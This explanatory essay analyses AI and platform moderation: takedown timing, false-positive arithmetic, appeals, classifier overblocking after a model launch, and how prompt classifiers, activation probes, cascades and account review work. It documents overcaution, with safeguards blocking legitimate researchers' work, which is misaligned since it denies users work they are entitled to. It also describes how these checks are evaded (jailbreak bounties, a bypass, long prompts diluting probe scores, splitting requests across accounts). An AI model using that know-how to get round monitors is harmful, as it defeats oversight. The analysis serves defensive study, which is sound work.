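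Researchers disagree about which curve fits better. Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie (2016), in *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction*, compared three curves on Twitter data and found that the power law consistently did best. Zhang, Jing and Guo (2026), in *Forecasting user engagement and competing cascades in social media diffusion*, compared exponential decay with a truncated power law on the Chinese platform Weibo, and found that the exponential curve fitted better for both the most viral posts and the largest topics. But they followed each post for only ten hours, so they couldn't measure how much attention remains after 24 hours. Their model also fitted large chains badly. Only 14% of chains with more than 20 reposts passed a test of fit.

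Posts surely get some late attention, but the fitted power law probably overestimates it. For #climatescam, it places about 3% of a post's direct offspring more than a year after publication. If offspring stopped after a week and n∗ stayed at 0.75, the reduction from a 24-hour removal would be about 15% instead of 29%.

The choice of curve also affects estimates of n∗. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017), which covers the family of models used here, fits both curves to the same chain of retweets about a New York Times article. The power law gives an n∗ of 0.92 and exponential decay gives 0.997. This small difference raises the expected total from about 12 posts to about 330. Estimating n∗ from how fast a topic is growing is also risky. In simulations for *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026), the true value briefly rose to 1.10, and estimates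 based on growth ranged from 1.21 to 1.41. The formula for the total doesn't apply while n∗ is above 1.

Half-lives vary just as widely depending on what researchers count. Schneider and Rizoiu cite 24 minutes for Twitter posts in general. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* reports an average of 6.25 hours for posts that later received a correction from users, counting reposts over 36 hours. A platform using the formula needs to take all the inputs from the same kind of event.

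### The 24-hour rule

Schneider and Rizoiu chose 24 hours because they understood the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) to require removal within that time, but the adopted text sets no such deadline. A hosting company keeps its protection from liability for illegal content if it "acts expeditiously" once it knows about the content. Only the preamble mentions 24 hours. It cites a 2016 code of conduct on hate speech as an example of a benchmark for handling valid notices, and adds that other kinds of illegal content may need more or less time.

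The legal deadline also runs only from when the company learns of the content, whereas Δ runs from publication. If someone flags a #climatescam post six days after it is published and the platform removes it 24 hours later, Δ is seven days and the harm reduction is 20%, assuming the platform handles every descendant equally fast. The 29% reduction would require detecting the post as soon as it is published.

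### Harm that needs only one reader

This arithmetic doesn't apply to single-recipient harm, where the damage doesn't depend on a chain of further posts. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for usable instructions for making a toxin, and a classifier flags 95 of the requests. If it runs before delivery, five people get the instructions. If it runs an hour later, it flags the same 95 requests, but all 100 people already have the text, so the check helps only if someone stops the flagged users before they act. If closing accounts or calling the police stops one in ten of them, the later check prevents 9.5 cases instead of 95.

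If someone publishes the instructions, takedown matters again, though it achieves less than the table suggests. Suppose that 100,000 people would eventually read them and that one reader in 10,000 is able and willing to use them, for an average of ten dangerous readers. If the post spreads like #climatescam and views stand in for readers, removal at ten minutes cuts the readership by 78%, leaving an average of 2.2 dangerous readers. The chance that at least one dangerous reader sees the post is then 1 − e^(−2.2), or 89%. With removal at 24 hours, it is above 99%.

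## What wrongly blocked content costs at each stage

A check that runs before anyone has seen the content can prevent the most harm, but it has to run on all content, nearly all of which is acceptable, so its mistakes mostly affect people who did nothing wrong. How much harm those mistakes do depends on how many there are, whom they affect and whether anyone can correct them.

### Why rare harm means many wrong flags

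Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful exchanges and 9,999,000 acceptable ones. A check that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges flags 950 and misses 50. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 9,999 acceptable exchanges. Only 950 of its 10,949 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%, so it interrupts ten or eleven acceptable exchanges for each harmful one it stops.

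The next table keeps the same classifier and the same 10 million exchanges, and changes only the base rate.

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 1% |

A check for a rarer kind of harm wrongly flags about as many exchanges, and so interrupts about as many users, but catches far less. To reach a precision of 50% when 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a tenth of the rate assumed here.

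Meta's estimate for its own platforms implies a much higher precision, 80–90%. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, a January 2025 announcement, the company wrote that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what users produced, and that one or two in every ten of these actions "may have been mistakes". But if removals were a full 1% of content, the wrong ones would be 0.1–0.2% of everything posted, close to the false-positive rate of the imaginary chatbot check. The difference in precision comes mostly from the base rate. Meta didn't explain how it reached the estimate, and it was announcing looser moderation at the time, so it had little reason to play down its errors.

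A check with low precision can still be worth keeping. If each wrong block in the chatbot example wastes ten minutes of a user's time, users lose about 1,670 hours in total, or an hour and three-quarters for each harmful exchange stopped. That loss is easily justified if the check stops usable weapons instructions, but not if it only stops rude limericks. The average is a little misleading, since some wrong blocks waste much more than ten minutes, and some correct ones prevent nothing because the user gets the same answer from another model.

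### Who pays for the mistake

When a check wrongly blocks content at the generation stage, the user loses an answer. Usually nobody else knows, and there may be no one to appeal to. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* invites users to report wrong blocks through a feedback button and says the reports help the company narrow its safeguards. That may help later users, but the help page doesn't describe any review that would release the blocked answer. The user who was blocked can only reword the message or accept a reply from a weaker model.

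The user may also have to pay. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output appears by its classifiers for biology, AI development and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). It doesn't charge for early blocks in other categories, and says the three charged categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. When a classifier stops an answer partway, the user pays for the text up to that point, and an answer from the replacement model costs extra.

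Like Anthropic, other AI companies often offer users little recourse. Researchers at the University of Chicago (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools, along with Reddit discussions about them. The policies covered moderation at length but were vague about how users could appeal. On Reddit, people complained about both the blocks and the support they got afterward. Reddit threads overrepresent annoyed users, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens.

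When a platform wrongly blocks a post at the distribution stage, the speaker loses an audience, and the people who would have seen the post will probably never hear about it. After repeated strikes, the speaker can lose the whole account, including followers built up over years. Restoring the post is only a partial remedy, for the same reason that late removal is. If a platform wrongly removes a post after one hour and restores it two days later, most of the people who would have reacted to it may have moved on, unless the ranking system treats it as new.

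An error at the consumption stage hides the content from only one reader. If a filter blurs a harmless photograph, the reader can often click to reveal it, which takes a second or two. The error is this minor only when the reader can switch the filter off, which a child with a locked tablet or an employee on an office network can't do. With an AI agent, an input filter may discard a harmless web page without anyone noticing, and the agent may then give its user a poorer answer because it lacked that source.

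### Legal comments that disappeared

The best-known figures on over-removal are for social media comments. *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (The Future of Free Speech, 2024) examined deleted comments from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Legal experts judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of these comments to be legal, depending on the country and platform.

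These percentages aren't error rates, because spam and insults can be legal and still break a platform's rules. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and it isn't censorship when commenters delete their own comments.

If illegal comments are rare, most deleted comments can be legal even when moderators delete only a small share of the legal ones. To show that a platform removes too much, we would need to know what share of all legal comments it deleted and how many of those broke no rule.

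The Future of Free Speech suggests that platforms, pages or channels may be removing too much to avoid penalties under national laws. That is possible, but the percentages would look much the same if moderators were just deleting spam. It is clearer that only 25% of the pages and channels publicly disclosed specific moderation practices of their own. On the rest, a commenter could follow all of Facebook's rules and still break one that the page's owner had never published.

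### Why few appeals don't prove few errors

The Digital Services Act gives users of large platforms in the European Union at least six months to appeal a platform's decision free of charge. The platform can't decide appeals by software alone. It must also publish how many appeals it received and how many decisions it reversed, though both numbers are easy to misread.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 150,000 of them wrongly. If 2% of the wrongly treated users appeal, along with 0.5% of those whose posts did break the rules, the platform receives 3,000 justified appeals and 4,250 unjustified ones. Reviewers who decide every case correctly will reverse 41% of the appealed decisions, or 0.3% of all removals. The published numbers don't include the true error rate of 15%, and both the 41% a critic might quote and the 0.3% the platform might quote are poor estimates of it.

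People may not appeal because the post was a passing remark that isn't worth a form, because it is no longer timely, or because they expect another automated refusal. Someone whose post the ranking system quietly demoted may not know there is anything to appeal. People who depend on an account for their income probably appeal more than casual users, so appeals also give a distorted picture of which kinds of content a platform gets wrong.

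A better method is to draw a random sample of removed posts and have people who don't know the original decision judge them again. The Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which in principle should produce such numbers. Chatbot providers could review a sample of blocked requests in the same way, but this would measure only the classifier's precision. To estimate its false-positive rate, they would also need to know how much acceptable traffic it had let through.

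### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with some of its safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone else, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Requests that the classifiers flagged went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

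The 5% counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and includes requests that deserved a block, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over people who use the model in very different ways. Hypothetically, if biologists and security researchers accounted for 4% of sessions and all of those fell back, the overall figure could still be below 5%. Independent testers had a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes organisations that could not fully evaluate the model, and shows a 100% fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark, so treating a score from that benchmark as Fable's would be misleading.

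A restriction aimed at a much smaller share of use caused at least as much anger. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic at first applied it without telling users, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The people affected were often testing the limits of advanced models or building infrastructure on them, work that depends on knowing which system produced a result. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Users who know about a block can at least work around it, although a notice doesn't reduce the number of errors.

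People who otherwise admired the model also complained. Tech Brew reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found that the guardrails tripped "way too often". Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, later told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). These are heavy users' impressions, and none includes a count of how many requests went through.

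A few weeks earlier, a classifier on Claude Opus 4.7 blocked a request from a writer at AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. The writer was covering a worm that targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and had asked Claude Code to explain how the malicious script stole credentials. Defenders need that explanation to find out what the worm took, but it could also help someone write a better worm.

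### Whether the errors have fallen

Anthropic has since loosened some safeguards and tightened others. In late June it trained a new cybersecurity classifier to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The August update to the biology classifier loosened safeguards, as did Fable 5.1, released in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the new model.

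Part of that 60% comes from a rule change, because Anthropic now lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Users benefit either way, but the figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. According to Fable 5.1's system card, its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin given the model's greater cyber capabilities.

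Anthropic uses the term "false positive" in two ways, which makes progress harder to judge. The system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, but *Redeploying Fable 5* applies the term to harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A student's innocent question that falls inside the safety margin is a false positive only under the second definition. A reported fall in false positives means little unless the provider says which definition it used.

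### Why providers accept the errors

Anthropic's main reason is that a miss could be catastrophic, while a wrong block is usually an annoyance. In biology, it is also hard to tell good intentions from bad ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request to study how a venom sharply lowers blood pressure might come from a drug developer or a poisoner, and a better classifier can't tell them apart if they write the same words.

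Another reason for the broad block was that, according to Anthropic, waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months. Accepting the block seems a reasonable trade overall, although the biologists whose requests it blocked were not the people who gained most from the earlier release.

The third reason concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the safeguards. Anthropic sets the classifier to pass only requests that look clearly safe. This wrongly blocks some harmless requests, but it also makes the classifier harder to evade. A weak jailbreak may get a borderline request through, but that request is probably harmless. Getting dangerous material takes a stronger jailbreak.

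The Amazon bypass tested this argument. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so by its account the jailbreak had reached only the margin. The US government still placed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. A few more interrupted debugging sessions must have seemed minor compared with losing the model. A provider in that position has good reason to block whatever would look bad in a report, even when the block prevents little harm.

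Customers push for less blocking, since frustrated ones can leave. But the people who would suffer from a cyberattack or a pathogen are mostly not customers, so they can't push for more blocking by changing providers. For severe harms, then, complaints about overblocking are a poor guide to how much blocking is right, though they are much better evidence about which blocks are pointless.

### Answering with a weaker model

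A fallback makes each wrongful block less harmful, but it doesn't reduce how often they happen. Someone who asks Fable what protein is loses almost nothing when Opus answers, but a researcher designing a protein may lose the one capability that made Fable worth paying for. Opus's own safeguards can also block the request again.

The conversation also stays on Opus after the flagged request, until the user switches it back. The same safeguards may then trigger again because the flagged message is still in the conversation, though editing that message often helps. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get no automatic fallback unless they set one up. A blocked request returns the status code that normally means success, along with a reason for stopping, so a program that ignores the reason could treat an empty answer as a real one.

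### Verified access

Another remedy is to loosen the safeguards for users whose identity has been verified. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals, after checking their identity and work. The program has had three tiers since October 2026, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them in detail.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
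|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; reviewed with the US government |

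An individual applicant must provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for its own red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) must provide proof of a security programme, confirmation that someone has authorised each test, and evidence of the testers' skill. All members must normally let Anthropic retain their data. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems has to apply again for each service. Even approved users may have some content wrongly blocked.

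Verification can be quick for someone who qualifies. In one case, under the earlier version of the programme, the writer at AppSec Santa was verified about three hours after the block. That delay is tolerable for an article, but perhaps not for a company in the middle of an attack.

The approach makes sense because of base rates. If only 1 in 100,000 exchanges among verified professionals is harmful, 99% of the exchanges that the classifier from the first table flagged in that group would be harmless. Loosening the classifier for that group would give up very little protection, provided that impostors and thieves stay out. Anthropic's security requirements address the theft of API keys, the passwords that programs use. Defense Access currently requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will ban long-lived keys from 15 December.

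Verification does much less for everybody else, because students, hobbyists and people with a passing question won't send in a passport to get one answer. Suppose 6,000 of the 9,999 wrong flags fall on professionals, and verification removes half of those. About 7,000 wrong flags remain. If all the harmful requests come from unverified users, precision rises only from 9% to 12%.

Some professionals can't join the programme either. Anthropic may reject an organisation because of its legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, or because its main customers are military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. The security researcher Helton,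 in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to the identity checks required of banks and notes that it ties offensive security research to a verified identity. Researchers with good reasons to stay anonymous remain under the stricter safeguards.

Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists had only just enrolled its first participants in September. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, but the programme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A doctoral student at a small university might do equally legitimate work and have no way to apply.

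### Explanations and appeals

A notice that names the category of a block has little downside. It saves the user from guessing and lets testers discard results that came from the wrong model. A more detailed explanation is riskier because an attacker could use it to find the exact wording that gets through. This is less of a problem when platforms explain the removal of a single post, since the author usually needs to know which rule it broke to contest the decision.

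Appeals suit posts better than chatbot answers. A removed post still exists, so a reviewer can read it in context, and restoring it has some value for later readers. Someone who asked a chatbot a question will usually have given up or gone elsewhere before a reviewer could reply. Appeals might still be worth offering to users whose work a classifier repeatedly blocks, because one decision could prevent many later errors. Appeals matter most for account bans, at whatever stage a provider or platform imposes them, because a wrong ban blocks everything the user would have done next.

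## Screening at generation, from the prompt to the account

To block less harmless use without missing more harmful use, a provider needs better checks, or several checks that make different mistakes. It can examine the prompt, the model's activations, the prompt and answer together, the answer as it streams, or a whole account's history. The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which tested their own systems. Anthropic's tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's cover cyberattacks.

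### The prompt

A prompt classifier scores the user's text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained a language model for this job. The researchers started from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permitted explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. Another language model wrote sample requests and answers for each rule, and the researchers added variety by translating and paraphrasing them. If the rules change, the company can generate new samples and retrain the classifier. The permitted topics matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may flag all chemistry.

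The classifier has to read the entire prompt before approving it, so a long document can delay the answer unless the main model starts work in the meantime. Longer prompts and larger classifiers require more computation. The classifier typically fails when a prompt looks harmless but leads to a harmful answer, so the 2025 design added a second classifier that read only the answer.

Anthropic tested two versions of this pair. It invited 405 outsiders to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical.

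A later version raised refusals on Claude's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The long human test used an earlier version, so the 2025 results don't show that one system could both do well in that test and keep refusals tolerable.

### The activations

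The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant to get a score. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers work out the cost for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They assume that it has 46 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token:

46 layers × 4,096 activations × 2 operations (a multiplication and an addition) ≈ 377,000 operations per token

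A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch. Language models need roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion. The small classifier would therefore add about 15% to the computation needed to run the model, and the probe less than 0.001%. If both assumed dimensions were twice as large, the probe would need four times as many operations, which would still be negligible.

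Because the model has already computed the activations, a probe can give a new score after every token with almost no delay. Training it to do so is harder, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

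Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by giving more weight in training to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. A token's weight is proportional to e^z, where z is its raw score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The harmless opening then has little influence. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

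The researchers tried the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attempts to get weapons information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Stored attempts are also easier to stop than a person who adapts to the probe.

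Google DeepMind's probes, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read only the prompt. They use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers found that probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones, which ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

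| Check | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Probe chosen for further tests, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

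The misses came from averaging scores across the whole prompt. A harmful passage of 100 tokens makes up a tenth of a 1,000-token prompt but only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token one, so it barely changes the average. Using the highest score instead avoids this but causes false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt will probably contain something that looks bad in isolation. As a compromise, the chosen probe checks for a short run of suspicious tokens. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

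The chosen probe did worse where the harm was less obvious. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. But Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short, legitimate cybersecurity questions, about twice the probe's rate.

A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the provider has to train a new one for each new model. An outside company that sees only text can't use one.

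### The prompt and answer together

An exchange classifier scores the prompt, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it. Because it reads the answer together with the prompt, it can recognise a harmful answer that looks harmless on its own. For a test on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic replaced the 2025 pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. This increased the compute used for checking by 50%, because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

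The researchers measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Paid testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, so the rate roughly halved.

Two discoveries are too few to establish that the exchange classifier is better. At the older design's rate, the testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, and they would have found two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The discovery rate also depends on the testers' skill and persistence. The exchange classifier is still plausibly better, since it reads the whole exchange rather than only the answer.

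An exchange classifier fails when the conversation doesn't reveal the user's purpose, as when a drug developer and a poisoner ask the same question about snake venom.

### The answer as it streams

The output classifier in the 2025 design took only the answer as input. After each token, it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the stream stopped if the estimate crossed the threshold. The classifier could reuse its computation from earlier tokens, so each new token needed little extra computation. Exchange classifiers and probes can also screen answers token by token.

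A streaming check has to classify an answer before it is complete. If it acts early, it may stop an answer that was about to turn into a safety warning. If it waits for better evidence, the user already has the text that provided it. Waiting does little harm when the first paragraph is background, but much more when a few lines contain the one detail the user lacked.

The software around the classifier can fail too. During the 2025 tests, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens, perhaps a long paragraph, after the classifier had flagged the output. A provider therefore needs to test what reaches the user as well as what the classifier scores.

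A streaming check is more likely to wrongly stop a long answer than a short one, because a single high score ends the answer. If each batch of tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of a wrongful stop is 1 in 10,000 for an answer of ten batches and about 1 in 100 for an agent that writes 1,000 batches during a coding task. These figures are rough because real false alarms cluster in certain topics, but a threshold that suits short chats may interrupt long tasks too often.

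### Cascades

In the previous section's example, a check on 10 million exchanges produced 950 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, a precision of 9%. If a second check reads only the flagged exchanges and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, 855 correct and 500 wrong flags remain, and precision rises to 63%. The second check can be large and slow because it reads about 11,000 exchanges instead of 10 million. But the two checks together miss 145 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, up from 50 with the first check alone, because both have to catch each one.

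The 5% figure depends on the two checks making independent errors, so that the second is no more likely to flag a harmless exchange if the first has flagged it. This is optimistic, because two classifiers trained on the same examples will often wrongly flag the same exchanges, such as help with biology homework. If the second check confirmed 30% of the wrong flags, 3,000 would remain and precision would be only 22%.

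A probe helps here because it uses different evidence. On the stored attack attempts, Anthropic's researchers found that a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's score caught more attacks than using either alone.

A provider can limit the extra misses by lowering the first check's threshold. A wrong flag there uses some computing but doesn't interrupt anyone. Suppose the first check flags 990 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and 5.5% of the harmless ones, about 550,000. If the second check confirms 95% of the flagged harmful exchanges and 0.1% of the flagged harmless ones, the cascade ends with about 940 correct flags and 550 wrong ones. Precision is again 63%, but only about 60 harmful exchanges get through. The second check's task is much harder,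 since it must clear 99.9% of the harmless exchanges that the first check flagged.

The 5.5% figure comes from Anthropic's newer design, in which a probe checks every exchange. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic. A Haiku-based classifier then classifies the escalated exchanges, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The table compares this design with the earlier ones, including a new implementation of the 2025 pair.

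| Design | Computing cost of checks (2025 pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pair | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Most of the savings in computing come from the first stage. In the cascade of two language models, the first model reads every exchange and uses about a third as much computing per exchange as the second, which reads about 10% of them. If the second model uses 1 unit per exchange it reads, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, with more than three-quarters of that used by the first stage. Replacing the first model with a probe that uses almost no computing and escalates 5.5% of exchanges lowers the average to about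 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. If the new implementation of the 2025 pair also used 23.7% of the main model's computing, the newest design would use less than 1%.

The new system's refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for the new implementation of the old pair. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The new system refuses more than the cascade of two language models. These rates include correct refusals. They also apply to a narrow set of weapons topics, which is one reason they are so far below the share of sessions in which Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model.

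Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the newest design and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older pair's rate, they would have been expected to find about four high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This suggests that the newest design is more robust, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. A bounty programme may also miss attacks that a more determined group would find. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

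Google DeepMind's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to a larger model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Sending many more made the results worse, presumably because Flash's wrong answers then replaced correct ones from the probe.

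The "error" in that result is a weighted average in which wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt unrelated to cybersecurity counts ten times as much as missing an attack. Flash alone has an error of about 2%, even though it misses a fifth of the disguised attacks. This weighting makes sense for a service on which nearly all prompts are harmless, but a provider that considers one successful attack worse than annoying a thousand users would need different weights.

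The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If every prompt cost the same, passing 8% of them to the second stage would cost about a twelfth as much, so the lower reported cost probably reflects fewer or shorter prompts at that stage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic arrived at the same basic approach, but that cyber misuse is the harder problem. The two systems' error rates therefore don't show which system is better.

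### The account

Some misuse is visible only across multiple exchanges. A warm message to someone the user met online is ordinary, but the same message sent to fifty people under fifty names looks like a romance scam. A request for a comment on a tax bill in the voice of a retired nurse might come from a retired nurse, but an account that goes on to request 200 comments from invented nurses, farmers and veterans, all on the same side, is probably running an influence campaign.

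Repetition can turn a weak sign into strong evidence. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and some sign appears in 20% of scammers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. If the provider sees the sign in one request, the chance that the user is a scammer is about 1 in 500. Over 100 requests, a scammer will show the sign about 20 times and an ordinary user about once. A rule that flags accounts showing the sign in at least ten of those requests would catch more than 99% of the scammers and, if the sign appeared independently in each request, would flag only about one ordinary account in 13 million.

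Requests from the same account won't be independent. A marketing agency sends similar messages all day, and a novelist writing about a con artist may trigger the sign in half of all requests. Such users are rare, but if they are as common as scammers, half of the flagged accounts are innocent. This is the typical failure of account review, and a good reason to have a person read the record before a ban. Scammers can also escape detection by spreading their requests over many accounts. If 100 requests are split among 20 accounts, each account shows the sign about once, and the rule catches nobody unless the provider can link the accounts.

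Reviewers can also use evidence from outside the conversation. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of a disinformation campaign whose appearance on social media can reveal the purpose of the requests behind it. They argue that judging an account with hundreds of queries is much easier than judging each query as it comes, and that patient human analysis works better than real-time automated checks on subtle cases. At the time, AI companies had published little about how well such monitoring worked.

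Account review can take little computing, since it can work from summaries and look closely at only a few accounts. Its main drawbacks are the analysts' time it requires and the loss of privacy, but it is also slow. Suppose a scammer uses 200 answers a day and would continue for 30 days. If the provider closes the account after three days, it prevents 5,400 answers, as long as the scammer doesn't open another account, but 600 are already in use. Account review therefore works well against a long campaign, but it doesn't help if the user needed only the first answer.

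### Does the provider have enough context?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that refusing the right requests can make a model safe. Their best example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are in the attached file. The only malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

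They make the same argument about biology and disinformation. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. A model trained to refuse will therefore miss real misuse and block innocent requests. They conclude that the main defences belong downstream, where attackers use the output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well on emails that people wrote.

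Much of this argument about models also applies to a provider's classifiers, which often have no more context than the model. The argument applies least to account review, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a possible advantage of models that stay on the provider's computers. They also allow exceptions for content that is bad however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

They first listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as an exception, then withdrew it because a model can't determine whether the person depicted has consented. They still think many developers are right to block all nudity. The model lacks context here just as it does with phishing, but users lose far less when it refuses to make nude pictures than when it refuses to write emails. So the objection depends on how much users lose from a broad block as well as on the missing context.

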